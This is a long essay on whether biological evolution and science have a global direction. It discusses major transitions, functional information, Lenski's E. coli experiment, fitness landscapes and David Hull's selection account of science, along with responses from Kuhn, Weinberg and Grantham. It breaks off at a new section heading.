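Some increases in complexity seem too important to attribute to random spread. Single-celled organisms without a nucleus joined to form the first eukaryotic cell, the kind of cell that plants and animals have. Eukaryotic cells later formed multicellular organisms, and some of these formed colonies, as ants do. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry discussed these transitions and others, such as the origin of the genetic code, in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and did not take the transitions as evidence of a general law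 of progress.

Marcot and McShea call the rise in the maximum number of hierarchical levels one of the most certain trends in the history of life (*Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, 2015). But a maximum can rise passively. If life starts with single cells, and lineages gain and lose levels equally often, some lineage will eventually reach a level that none had reached before.

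There have been too few major transitions to show whether gains are more likely than losses. Marcot and McShea therefore looked at minor ones, in which a group of organisms becomes more or less like a single individual. For example, a loose colony may become more integrated, or its members may go back to living alone. Bryan Danforth and colleagues found in 2003 that one group of social bees had returned to solitary life several times.

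Marcot and McShea used published family trees from many parts of the tree of life to estimate the rates at which hierarchical complexity increased and decreased. In most analyses they could not reject the hypothesis that the rates were equal, and several groups showed a bias towards decreases. They concluded that hierarchical complexity has no strong tendency to increase. The analyses may have missed a real difference, especially on trees with few changes. Minor transitions may also be easier to reverse than major ones, since a human cell, for example, has little prospect of returning to an independent life. Still, if something had been pushing life strongly up the hierarchy, one would expect these comparisons to lean towards increases, and they do not.

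### A law of increasing functional information?

Some scientists think a general law explains these trends. Wong and colleagues (2023) propose in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* that a system's functional information will increase over time when the system undergoes selection for one or more functions. They intend this law to cover all evolving systems, living or not.

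Functional information measures how rare it is for a configuration to perform a function well. If F is the fraction of all possible configurations that do at least as well as a given one, that configuration has −log₂ F bits of functional information. In Dawkins's weasel program, about 65 per cent of all strings match the target in at least one place, so a string with one match has about 0.6 bits. Only one of the 27^28 possible strings matches the target everywhere, so it has about 133 bits.

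The mineralogist Robert Hazen, who helped develop the proposed law, hoped this measure would capture the "increasing complexity of all kinds of evolving systems", as Quanta Magazine (2025) reports. In 2007, he and the biologist Jack Szostak ran a simulation in which mutating algorithms evolved to carry out computations, and functional information rose as the algorithms evolved.

Wong and colleagues name three sources of selection: static persistence, dynamic persistence and the generation of novelty. Static persistence means that some arrangements last longer than others, as a stable mineral outlasts an unstable one. This sense of selection is much broader than Hull's, which requires copying.

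However, functional information depends on the function. If someone replaces the target of the weasel program, a string with 133 bits for the old target will usually have about one bit or less for the new one. So the proposed law gives a direction only while selection favours the same function. Cave fish that lose their eyes lose functional information for seeing, but this does not violate the law, because selection for seeing has stopped.

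A defender could say that all the functions in the biosphere should be counted together, since new ones keep appearing and many old ones survive. An increase in that total would amount to a global direction. But testing this claim requires a list of functions and a way to count the possible configurations for each. That is feasible for short strings or small programs, but not for a forest.

McShea made a similar complaint in 1996 about older definitions of complexity that nobody could apply to real organisms. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* (2025) still attributes the debate's persistence to the lack of a suitable measure. It proposes measuring the complexity of an organism's schedule of survival and reproduction, because selection acts directly on that schedule, but the comparison across species has only been planned.

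### Replaying the tape

Another way to look for direction is to ask whether evolution would go the same way twice. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in Canada that preserves animals from about half a billion years ago. He thought luck had largely decided which of these animals left descendants, so a replay would produce quite different forms of life, and almost certainly not humans.

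Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on the Burgess Shale Gould relied on, came to the opposite view. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. For example, vertebrates and octopuses both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor did not. Conway Morris inferred that only a limited number of solutions work, and that many of them would evolve again, including something like human intelligence. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* reports that he also thinks life may be close to the limits of biological complexity, with the human brain as an outstanding exception.

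How much convergence there is depends partly on how closely two things must match to count. Crabs are a favourite example because several groups of crustaceans separately evolved a crab-like body. *Morphological diversity in true and false crabs* compared their shapes and found only partial support for convergence. Porcelain crabs were close in shape to some true crabs, but king crabs were mostly far from them.

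Neither side denies the other's examples. They disagree about which pattern is more common or more important, and listing examples does little to settle that. The thought experiment is also ambiguous, as the philosopher John Beatty pointed out in 2006. Gould sometimes meant that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, and sometimes that the outcome depends on what happened earlier. Experiments with microbes can test both claims.

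### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from the same strain. They live in flasks, fed by a small amount of glucose. Each day his laboratory moves one per cent of every population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations. Researchers can revive the frozen bacteria to make them compete with their descendants, or to restart a population from an earlier point.

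Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that after 50,000 generations, average fitness, measured as growth in direct competition with the ancestor, had risen to about 1.7 times the ancestor's. Well over half of the gain came in the first 10,000 generations, but a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly, fitted the data better than a curve that levels off. The twelve populations followed similar paths, and cells became larger in all of them. So with a fixed environment and a common ancestor, evolution can be quite repeatable, and fitness can keep rising for tens of thousands of generations.

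The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations no population could live on it, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500 only one population had evolved the ability, and it became much larger as a result.

The ability to use citrate may have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. Or earlier mutations in that population might have made the final step possible. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from 60 clones (single revived bacteria and their offspring) from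 the first 15,000 generations. Later clones were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. The researchers concluded that some change by generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve, which is an example of Beatty's second kind of contingency, where the outcome depends on the history.

It is less clear that using citrate is intrinsically hard to evolve. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained dozens of citrate-using strains of *E. coli*, some within 100 generations, by selecting directly for the ability. They attributed the long wait in Lenski's experiment to its conditions, in which the bacteria receive fresh glucose every day. The replay result still holds, because it compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions. But the 2016 result means that the probability of an outcome depends on the standard of selection as well as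 on the genes.

### A landscape with 514 peaks

Lenski's experiment shows the paths that evolution took, but not most of those it could have taken. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues from Andreas Wagner's group in Zurich measured nearly all the possibilities for a very small piece of the *E. coli* genome. They edited nine letters of the gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. These letters code for three of the enzyme's amino acids and have 4^9, or 262,144, possible versions. The team measured the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the versions by growing them together in the presence of the drug and counting how common each was before and after.

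About 93 per cent of the versions hardly worked. The team set aside the useless versions that had no working neighbours, which left a connected landscape of 135,178 versions. It had 514 peaks, which are versions that lose fitness if any single letter is changed. Of these peaks, 408 were less fit than the ordinary version of the gene. Only 74 were high peaks, which gave the bacteria at least a hundred times the usual resistance.

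Wright had worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks in a landscape like this. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations that started from random versions and could only move uphill. Of these, 76.5 per cent reached a high peak. In a more realistic simulation with competition between strains, 73.1 per cent of 2,600 populations reached one, usually within 10,000 generations.

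The high peaks are easy to reach because many paths lead to them. A typical high peak can be reached uphill from more than 93,000 versions, compared with only 28 for a typical low peak. All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids at the middle position, and most of the successful populations acquired one of these first, after which they had many paths to a high peak.

Chance largely determines which high peak a population reaches. The team started 1,000 populations from each of 1,000 versions. Populations from the same starting point reached about 30 different high peaks on average, and only about 36 per cent of them reached the most common one. Resistance was therefore fairly predictable, but the genes that produced it were not. This is Beatty's other kind of contingency, in which the same starting point leads to different outcomes.

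These hidden differences can matter later. Some of the high-fitness variants also resist a chemically modified form of trimethoprim and others do not, so populations that had done equally well could fare differently if the drug changed.

The 75 per cent figure comes from one landscape in one environment, so it shouldn't be treated as a general fact about evolution. A different dose or temperature would give a different landscape, as Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* points out. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, repeated the simulation and got almost the same figure, 76.4 per cent. They then analysed five other measured landscapes, including one for a yeast gene and one for the coronavirus spike protein. The chance of reaching the top 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent across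 all six landscapes.

In every case this was better than the 14 per cent expected if all peaks were equally easy to reach. Li and Zhang found that the chance fell from 96.3 to 26.4 per cent as they made artificial landscapes more rugged. So populations tend to reach higher peaks more often than lower ones, but the size of the difference varies a great deal.

### Why outcomes repeat

Populations can arrive at the same result because they face the same problem, or because few solutions are available. Both reasons applied to the bacteria exposed to trimethoprim. Every population had to cope with the drug, and almost every version of the enzyme that worked well had one of two amino acids at a particular position. Octopuses and vertebrates likewise had to form images with the same kind of light, and optics allows only a few designs.

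Constraints can also make evolution repeat itself, even when the results are not especially good. Related species inherit similar genes and ways of developing, so the same mutations are likely to turn up in each. Lenski's populations shared an ancestor as well as an environment, which makes their similarity weaker evidence for Conway Morris's view than the similarity between octopus and vertebrate eyes. Gould could accept Lenski's results without giving up his claim about the Burgess Shale. His replay would have different mutations, climates and competitors, so its lineages might never face the same problems.

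Populations could reach the same end from very different starting points, which would be a stronger argument for a goal, without anyone having set that end. The fish in an unchanging lake could do this if they were able to get to the best form from wherever they started. Lenski chose the glucose, the temperature and the daily transfers, but neither he nor anything in the flasks held a description of the bacteria that would do best there. If the same is true of nature, even a replay of evolution that ended with humans every time would show only that evolution reliably led to them, not that they were its goal.

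## Why did David Hull hold that science has a global direction?

Hull thought that science can keep progressing because the laws that scientists are looking for do not change. Scientists deliberately try to solve problems and find laws of nature, whereas nobody set a goal for the evolution of life. But Hull thought that scientists' efforts were at best part of the explanation for scientific progress.

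### From analogy to a general account

Others had compared science with evolution before Hull. The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a series of conjectures and attempts to refute them. Heintz (2018) explains in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology* that the psychologist Donald Campbell adopted this account and saw it as a case of "blind variation and selective retention". New variants arise without regard to whether they will succeed, and those that succeed stay. According to Stein and Lipton (1989) in *Where Guesses Come From*, Campbell used this principle to explain why organisms fit their environments, vision fits what is there, and scientific theories fit the world. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a similar model in his 1972 book *Human Understanding*. At each stage, scientists have a pool of competing ideas, and a selection process determines which survive. Bradie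 (1991), in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*, regards Hull's model as a descendant of Toulmin's.

Hull complained that most earlier authors had started from genes and reasoned by analogy to ideas, which makes any difference between the two look like an objection. He preferred to define selection in general terms and ask whether each process meets the definition. The immune response helps his case because biologists count it as selection even though it differs from the evolution of species as radically as science does. Hull cites Toulmin and Campbell for this strategy, so he was developing their approach as much as replacing it.

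Bradie doubts that the general account explains much. Hull concedes that the specific mechanisms in biology and science are quite different, and we may learn very little about either from a description broad enough to cover both. Similarly, Aristotle's definition of motion as the actualisation of what is potential covers many kinds of change but leaves out the important details.

### The differences that Hull dismissed

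Critics had listed many differences between biological evolution and the growth of science. Hull thought that most of them came from mistakes about biology.

- **Speed.** Ideas supposedly evolve faster than organisms. Hull answers that viruses evolve faster than ideas do in even the most active areas of research, while large animals and plants evolve more slowly. He adds that if each copying of an idea counts as a generation, both evolve at the same rate per generation by definition. This second reply is mere bookkeeping, but the first is enough.
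- **Discrete units.** Genes are supposedly separate particles, while ideas have no clear boundaries. But the stretch of DNA that passes on intact varies in length, and in a species that has shrunk to a few individuals, whole genomes may be copied as single units.
- **Borrowing between lineages.** Scientists in one field can take ideas from another, but species also exchange genes, especially among plants. Hull suspects that the merging of ideas from separate groups of scientists is rarer than talk of great "syntheses" suggests. He admits that nobody had collected the data to compare the two, so this objection is unresolved.

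Another common objection is that science is "Lamarckian", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, because scientists pass on what they have learnt, while organisms do not pass on bodily characteristics acquired during their lives. Hull replies that this is literally false, since the axioms of quantum theory do not enter anyone's genes. It also fails as a metaphor, because in his account ideas correspond to genes rather than to bodily characteristics. Passing something on is not enough to make inheritance Lamarckian, since a mother giving her baby fleas would then count as an example.

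Hull concedes that genes copy themselves while ideas need scientists to copy them, but he does not think this rules out a common account of both. Sterelny (1994), in *Science and selection*, is less sure, arguing that the distinction between replicators and interactors fits science much less well than biology. An electrical engineer, he writes, "is not a voltmeter's way of making another voltmeter". Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, replies that if using voltmeters makes engineers more successful than their rivals, voltmeters will spread. This seems right, and it is all that Hull's definition of selection requires.

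Hull spent longest on the objection about intention. Darwin argued from what breeders achieve on purpose to what nature can achieve without a purpose, and Hull pointed out that this would be a mistake if having a purpose made a process fundamentally different. He also predicted that biologists would soon be able to produce any mutation they wanted. He doubted that this would convert his critics, so he concluded that intention was not their real objection. He also observed that all scientists try to solve problems but few succeed, so it would be hard to notice the difference if they stopped trying.

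This last argument is weak, because a low success rate can still be far higher than the rate without any aim. A search that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts usually fails, but it still succeeds far more often than random typing, which would almost never produce the sentence about the weasel. Stein and Lipton remark that if scientific conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually come up with hypotheses about asteroids rather than about steroids.

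The comparison with breeders is better, but it covers only how scientists choose among ideas. Scientists also produce those ideas, with a problem in mind, while breeders choose among variants that nature has supplied.

### Guided guesses

The philosopher Paul Thagard had already used this difference against the whole approach in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* (Thagard 1980), which calls the similarities between biological and scientific development superficial. Scientists think up hypotheses in response to the problems they face, whereas a mutation does not become more likely because an organism needs it. Scientists also want their ideas to succeed. Thagard says that, unlike genes, "theories have people trying to make them better", a line that Stein and Lipton quote. Stein and Lipton attribute the same point about aims to a 1982 paper by Hull himself.

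Toulmin conceded that variation and selection are "coupled" in science, meaning that the factors that determine which ideas survive also affect which ideas arise. Stein and Lipton think he conceded this too quickly. They argue that scientists' guesses are blinder than they look, and that the guidance that does exist has a counterpart in biology.

They use an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show how blind guessing can look like knowledge. A con man tells half the gamblers on a mailing list that a team will win and the other half that it will lose. The next week he writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and again predicts a win to half of them and a loss to the other half. If he starts with 1,024 gamblers, after five weeks 32 of them will have received five correct predictions in a row, and may well think he can see the future. A scientist's bad guesses can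 be just as hard to see. She may have forgotten them or never been conscious of them, and she may invent good reasons for a lucky guess afterwards.

Stein and Lipton don't think this is enough to explain something like Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Scientists also use heuristics, rules or habits that restrict the guesses they consider. For example, a chemist puzzled by a compound will probably start with explanations that have worked for similar compounds.

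Heuristics are like preadaptations in biology. A wing needs too many changes to appear in one mutation, but a half-wing may have been useful for something else, such as trapping insects, and then made a wing possible. Similarly, a heuristic may be left over from an earlier guess that worked. It may have come from another heuristic, but Stein and Lipton hold that the chain must end either in a blind guess or in something innate, which they leave to biology. They treat a scientist's intentions the same way, because they think intentions can affect variation only by restricting it.

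This plausibly explains where the guidance comes from, but the guesses are still guided. Stein and Lipton themselves explain that mutations are blind because their likelihood does not depend on their benefits. Scientists keep a good heuristic because it makes useful guesses more likely than useless ones. A half-wing makes a wing possible, but a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would improve the half-wing.

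Heintz adds that the same knowledge helps a scientist think of an idea and helps other scientists understand and value it. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness in mechanics helped it spread. So Toulmin seems to have been right that variation and selection are coupled in science, at least to some degree.

### The argument from a fixed goal

Hull does accept that science is progressive in a way that evolution is not clearly so. He claims this only for certain areas of science, and he offers fairly modest evidence for it, which is that later theories are sometimes better than earlier ones even by the criteria of people who supported the earlier ones. But he also thinks there is a reason to expect progress. His argument takes up about a page of his 1988 paper in the journal *Biology and Philosophy*, which summarises the theory of a much longer book, Hull's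 *Science as a Process* (1988). It has five steps:

1. Scientists' intentions speed science up, because people solve the problems they are working on more often than other problems. But intentions are not enough to give science a global direction.
2. Behaviour that aims at a goal has a global direction only if the goal stays put.
3. Many aspects of the environments to which organisms must adapt keep changing, so lineages adapt only locally.
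4. Laws of nature exist and do not change.
5. Science can therefore progress globally as well as locally when scientists look for these laws.

Hull concludes that conceptual evolution, especially in science, "is both locally and globally progressive", but the other steps in his argument show at most that it can be.

None of the argument's steps depends on copying, variation or selection, so Thagard could accept the whole argument while denying that science is a selection process. Guided guesses would not lead to lasting progress if the laws of nature kept changing at random. Blind variation can lead to lasting improvement if the standard is fixed. The weasel program's copying errors are random, and the mutations in Lenski's bacteria were not directed at a goal, but the program's output and the bacteria both kept improving. Hull likewise says that lineages fail to progress globally because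 their environments change, not because variation is blind or selection is unintentional.

The argument also assumes that scientists keep looking for the same laws. Bouterse doubts that Hull can rely on this, because Hull writes in *Science as a Process* that "the nature of science is constantly under negotiation". Grantham (1994), in *Does science have a "global goal?"*, finds a deep tension in Hull's claim that selection drives both evolution and science but makes only science globally progressive.

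### Does the goal have to stay put?

The second step is true if a global direction means approaching the same end throughout. But a moving goal can also keep a process rising on the same measure, just as a dog chasing a moving car down a straight road keeps going in one direction. Hull seems to have meant approaching the same end, since a theory can come closer to describing a law correctly.

A global direction requires that whatever would satisfy the general aim stays the same, not just the aim itself. Hull grants that the global goal of natural selection may well be increased adaptation, a goal that never changes if described so generally. The scientists in his imaginary world of haphazard change also keep the same general aim. But the thickness of fur that makes an animal well adapted depends on the climate. If gravity works the same way everywhere and always, by contrast, a theory that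 describes it correctly today will still do so in a thousand years.

The third step draws too sharp a contrast between organisms and scientists, because organisms live under the same laws of nature that scientists study. The way water bends light and resists swimmers, for example, does not change, so lineages can keep adapting to it. Scientists also work in surroundings that change a great deal, as new instruments appear, funding moves between subjects, and the colleagues they have to persuade retire.

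Both processes therefore take place in surroundings that are partly fixed and partly changing, so they must differ in which part determines what spreads. An animal with excellent eyes may still die of a new disease before passing on the genes for them. Science has the global direction that Hull describes only if, over the long run, the spread of a theory depends on how well it fits the laws of nature.

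### A fixed target is not enough

The weasel program needed a fixed target and a way to favor phrases that partly matched it. Similarly, for science to have a global direction, the laws of nature must affect which theories scientists keep along the way.

The effect can be small, because a slight bias adds up, as it does when lineages are slightly more likely to grow than to shrink. Suppose scientists repeatedly choose between two versions of a theory, one a step closer to the true law and the other a step further away. If they choose the closer version 55 per cent of the time, they will gradually approach the law. At 50 per cent they make no progress on average, and at 45 per cent they gradually move away, even though the law is fixed in all three cases.

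Bouterse gives an example in which a fixed target may have no effect. Medieval theologians judged one another's work, as scientists do, and some of their opinions spread while others died out. They were writing about God, whom they took to be eternal, but the success of an opinion may have depended on how well it suited the politics and culture of its time. If so, theology would have changed with politics and culture, and there would be no reason to expect theologians to converge on the truth about God.

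Hull thinks science is different because scientists test their ideas against the world, but he acknowledges that this testing has limits. Any set of observations is compatible with many theories. Scientists think of only a few of these, and they test only a small percentage of what each one implies. If the first observations happen to be misleading, a theory with serious defects may become prominent or a good one may disappear.

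Bad luck of this kind can even out over many tests, but a bias that all scientists share will not. Hull answers that rival scientists have different assumptions and career interests, so they are likely to test what a theory's supporters take for granted. On this view, progress in science depends on how scientists organise their work as well as on the constancy of nature.

### Sciences of changing things

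Hull's argument is about laws of nature, but many scientists study things that change, such as species, languages or economies. His paper suggests how a science of such things might still have a fixed target. He regards a species as a historical individual, with a beginning and an end, so he would not expect a law of nature about the dodo in particular. But he distinguishes between Carnivora, a branch of the tree of life, and carnivorous animals, meaning all animals that eat and digest meat. There could be laws about carnivorous animals, which would still hold if all those alive today died out and others evolved.

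A science can therefore have a global direction if its practitioners look for permanent rules about how things change. In population genetics, for example, allele frequencies change all the time, but the Price equation describes the change correctly whatever the alleles are.

The past is also a fixed target, although it is not a law. Nothing can change what the dodo ate, so biologists may come closer to knowing it. However, the evidence may disappear. If every relevant bone has rotted away, the fact remains fixed but can no longer affect which theory biologists accept.

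The argument works less well for knowledge of how things are now. A doctor who finds out which strain of influenza is most common this winter will have to find out again next winter. Doctors may get better at identifying strains, but their list of common strains only tracks changes in the virus.

In some fields, a discovery can change what it describes. If traders learn that share prices rise every January, they will buy in December, and the January rise may disappear. This is similar to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type can lose its advantage by becoming common. Hull's argument gives no reason to expect lasting progress in predicting such prices, unless there are stable laws about how traders respond to predictions.

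### What Hull took for granted

The fourth step of Hull's argument is an assumption, because he admits at the end of his paper that he has not justified our belief in a knowable external world or in any regularities in nature.

This would be a serious problem if Hull wanted to prove that we should trust science, because much of our evidence for laws of nature comes from science and his argument would be circular. But Bradie reports that Hull did not think the contents and methods of science could be justified in the way philosophers had traditionally hoped. Hull wanted to explain how science works, and an explanation can take some things for granted, just as a biologist explaining why polar bears are white can assume that there is snow.

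The laws of nature may not even have to be constant. In Turney's simulations, populations came to match a moving target as long as it did not change too much at a time. If the laws drifted much more slowly than research progressed, scientists could still get closer to them, and their best theories would need only small corrections later.

Hull's other assumption, that we can come to know the external world, is harder to do without. If scientists could not check their theories against the world, unchanging laws would not give science a direction, just as an unchanging God need not give theology one. Hull says that his account starts from scientists' curiosity, their desire for credit and "the possibility of checking". Some of his opponents dispute that possibility. Bouterse describes sociologists of science who do not deny that there is an outside world, but whose approach leaves no way of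 linking scientific beliefs to it. They could accept that the laws of nature never change and still see no reason to think that science is getting closer to them.

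## Is there a fixed goal that science approaches?

Hull's argument depends on theories getting closer to unchanging laws of nature. Thomas Kuhn had already argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that science can improve without getting closer to anything.

### Kuhn's progress without a destination

Kuhn thought that scientists in a mature field work from a paradigm, an achievement such as Newton's mechanics that they all accept as a model. They learn from it which puzzles to work on and what a solution looks like. If every attempt to solve important puzzles fails for long enough, the field may go through a revolution and adopt a new paradigm.

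Kuhn expected the number and precision of solved puzzles to keep growing, even through revolutions, because of how scientists choose paradigms. They know which puzzles their field has solved and do not want to reopen them. So they usually adopt a new paradigm only if it seems to solve a well-known problem that nothing else can, and seems likely to keep most of what earlier paradigms could do. Some solutions are still lost, and a later science may have no explanation for something that scientists once thought they had explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* calls this "Kuhn-loss".

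In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn argued that an observer with no stake in either of two theories from the same line of descent should be able to tell which came later, as long as neither is too near the start of the line. The observer would compare how accurately the theories predict, how many different problems they solve and how specialised their subject matter is. In this sense Kuhn thought science was "unidirectional and irreversible". But he saw no consistent direction in theories' accounts of what the world is made of. He wrote that Einstein's general theory of relativity is, in some important respects, closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. He also doubted that anyone could compare a theory's objects with what is "really there", since any description of what is there already depends on some theory.

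Kuhn compared this view with Darwin's. Earlier evolutionists had thought evolution followed a plan, and many of Darwin's readers found the lack of one the hardest part of his theory to accept. Kuhn suggested that science likewise evolves from primitive beginnings but not towards any goal. The comparison works better for his point about goals than for his point about direction, because the evidence that anything has risen steadily across the whole history of life is weaker than he assumed.

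Kuhn therefore denied that science approaches a fixed end but accepted that it keeps improving by the same measure. He did not explain why science works. He asked, "What must the world be like in order that man may know it?" and left the question open. Hull's unchanging laws look like part of the answer. If nature's regularities kept changing, old solutions would stop working, so even Kuhn's kind of progress seems to need something fixed.

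### Weinberg's reply

The physicist Steven Weinberg replied to Kuhn in The New York Review of Books in 1998, arguing that physics does approach a fixed truth. He divides a modern physical theory into a "hard" part and a "soft" part. The hard part is the equations and an understanding of what the symbols mean in practice and where the equations apply. The soft part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain why the equations work. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, thought that electric and magnetic fields were tensions in the ether, a medium that filled space. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, but they still teach Maxwell's equations, which they now regard as a very good approximation. Weinberg thinks that the hard part of a mature theory is permanent, and that physics cumulatively approaches truth as these hard parts grow in scope and accuracy.

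Kuhn could accept much of this. Weinberg describes him as seeing "no overall improvement" in science, which is unfair, because Kuhn insisted that later theories solve more puzzles. They disagree about whether better equations are only better tools, as Kuhn thought, or also express something true about the world, as Weinberg thought.

Kuhn and Weinberg also disagree about how scientific fields develop. Kuhn expected specialties to keep branching, as species do. Weinberg thought physics looked more like evolution running backwards, with separate fields merging. Optics merged with the study of electricity and magnetism in Maxwell's time, and their combined theory later merged with theories of other forces into the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. Weinberg hoped that the next merger would include gravity.

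If science approaches a fixed target, lines of research that begin far apart should meet. But physicists also like unified theories, and this preference could produce mergers even if there is no such target. A merger is better evidence if it leads to successful predictions that the separate theories did not make. For example, Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s, confirming a prediction of Maxwell's unified theory of electricity, magnetism and light.

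Weinberg also argues that nobody would bother with physics if it only solved the problems that happen to be on our minds. This may well be true of physicists, but it is weak evidence that they find permanent truths, because the scientists in Hull's imaginary world of haphazard change would be just as keen to find them.

### Grantham's dilemma

Weinberg limits his claims to physics and neighbouring fields, whereas Hull wanted an account that also covered biology. In *Does science have a "global goal?"*, Grantham argues that Hull assumes a goal general enough to describe most scientific activity yet precise enough to guide research.

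It is hard to name a fixed goal that science approaches. "Find the laws of nature" covers a good deal of science, but it does not help a chemist decide which experiment to run or which of two theories to prefer. Astronomers tried for well over a thousand years to explain the motions of the planets by combining uniform circular motions, but that goal was no use to chemists, and astronomers gave it up after Kepler. So a goal specific enough to guide scientists is neither widely shared nor lasting. Grantham concludes that denying global progress would fit better with Hull's basic commitments.

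Hull could reply that the laws of nature only have to select theories, which they can do without guiding anyone, just as fish in an unchanging lake get closer to the best form without knowing what it is. But while badly shaped fish die out by themselves, a false theory has to be rejected by scientists, who judge it by the standards of their time. So Hull still needs these standards, however much they change, to favour theories that fit the same laws.

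Changing standards can do this in principle. Suppose the weasel program checks only half of the 28 places against its target sentence, and switches to the other half every ten generations. If the program miscopies one letter in a hundred, the unchecked half will lose only one or two of its 14 letters before the next switch, even if all 14 were correct. With batches of ten thousand copies, the checked half will usually gain at least one correct letter per generation until it is complete. The string gets close to the whole sentence and stays there because each temporary standard is part of the same fixed target. The losses in the unchecked half are a little like Kuhn-loss.

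### Standards of explanation

Scientists' standards have changed a great deal. Griffiths (2000), in *David Hull's Natural Philosophy of Science*, gives the example of John Herschel, an astronomer and writer on scientific method, who called on scientists to explain the origin of species. Darwin answered with a statistical and historical account, which was neither what Herschel wanted nor what Darwin had set out to provide. Darwin's theory also changed what counted as an adequate explanation of the origin of species.

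Griffiths's other example is action at a distance, in which one body affects another with nothing in between. Some of Newton's critics rejected his theory of gravity because it relied on such action. Later physicists came to accept it, and then field theories did away with it again. The standard for a good explanation roughly returned to where it had started, yet astronomers' predictions of the planets' positions kept getting better. At least one measure of success can therefore keep rising while scientists change their minds about what a good explanation is.

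Griffiths adds that scientists partly create what they study, for example by developing special organisms for laboratory research. If both the things to be explained and the standards of explanation change, it is hard to say what science is getting better at.

He suspects that Hull can avoid this difficulty by claiming less. The weaker claim is that science is outstandingly good at helping scientists achieve whatever goals they have at the time. When scientists change their goals, they can give reasons based on the theories, methods and standards they already have. This fits Hull's definition of science by its history, much as one might define a political party by its continuity rather than its founders' beliefs.

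Judging scientists' success by the goals of their own period makes Hull's view more plausible, but it gives up the global direction. Fisher's increase in fitness is similar, because it is relative to each generation's own standard. Scientists could become more successful by this measure by choosing easier goals. Having to give reasons for each change of goals makes this less likely, but a series of reasonable changes can still lead back to the original goals.

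### Does progress need an aim?

Philosophers still disagree about whether scientific progress depends on science having an aim. Choi describes two camps in *Progress in Science*. Alexander Bird (2023) and Jacob Stegenga (2026) think that science as an institution is partly defined by an aim, which Bird takes to be knowledge and Stegenga takes to be common knowledge. Finnur Dellsén (2025) and Insa Lawler (2025) deny that progress has to be defined by an aim. Lawler thinks standards for measuring improvement are enough.

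Choi takes a position in between. Military, medical and industrial research have such different aims from academic physics that no single aim is likely to cover them all. But Choi thinks progress still means getting closer to some aim, since without one nothing would distinguish progress from regress. For example, scrambling egg whites is a step backwards for somebody baking a chocolate cake, but not for somebody making breakfast. Choi suggests that philosophers stop looking for the aim that makes progress scientific and instead ask which aims in science are good.

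The philosopher Philip Kitcher has moved toward a similar view. In 1993 he defined scientific progress by goals that everyone shares or ought to share. By 2015 he had abandoned this definition, partly because a change may serve some goals better and others worse, and he saw no clear way to weigh the gains against the losses. He now describes progress as a series of steps with local goals, like those of a pianist working on her uneven trills.

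Local goals support only local progress. Lawler's standards could give science a global direction without an aim, but only if the same standards applied throughout its history, as Kuhn thought accuracy and the number of solved problems did.

### Landscapes with many dimensions

Even with a fixed standard, a science might get stuck on a low peak. Wright thought species could escape such peaks through random drift. Science seemed not to need drift, so many people concluded that it could not be a purely evolutionary process. Wilkins (2008), in *New paper by Wilkins*, responds by citing Sergey Gavrilets, who models how new species form. Gavrilets found that in a landscape with enough dimensions, a nearly level path almost always connects one good solution to another.

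Suppose 1,000 traits can each be present or absent, so that every combination has 1,000 neighbours that differ from it in one trait. If only one combination in 200 works, and the working ones are scattered at random, each working combination still has about five working neighbours, which have working neighbours of their own. A population can therefore change a great deal without passing through combinations that fail. Similarly, scientists might get from one good theory to a very different one by small changes, without having to accept worse theories in between.

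This removes an obstacle to Hull's account, but a level corridor doesn't favour one direction over the other. A theory that is high in the landscape also need not be close to the truth. *The Evolutionary Dimension of Scientific Progress* (Antonovskiy and Barash, 2021) reports that Wilkins includes sociological and psychological dimensions as well as an empirical one.

Antonovskiy and Barash use three dimensions of their own. The factual dimension concerns what a theory is about and what it explains, the social dimension concerns agreement among scientists, and the temporal dimension concerns a theory's predictions and its promise. Copernicus's theory, for example, kept the epicycles (small extra circles) of Ptolemy's astronomy and predicted the planets' positions hardly any better. But it was promising, and it explained that Jupiter seems to move backwards more often than Mars because the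 Earth overtakes Jupiter about every 13 months and Mars only about every 26. Antonovskiy and Barash conclude that it makes no sense to speak of a single peak, local or global, in such an environment.

This explains well how a theory can win before it is better in every way. It leaves open whether science has a direction, because theories might still keep improving in the factual dimension. Antonovskiy and Barash also say that communication mainly keeps itself going, and that describing the outside world is a vanishingly small part of what it does by comparison. If this were true of science, Hull's fixed laws would have little effect on which theories survive.

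### Can one false theory be closer to the truth than another?

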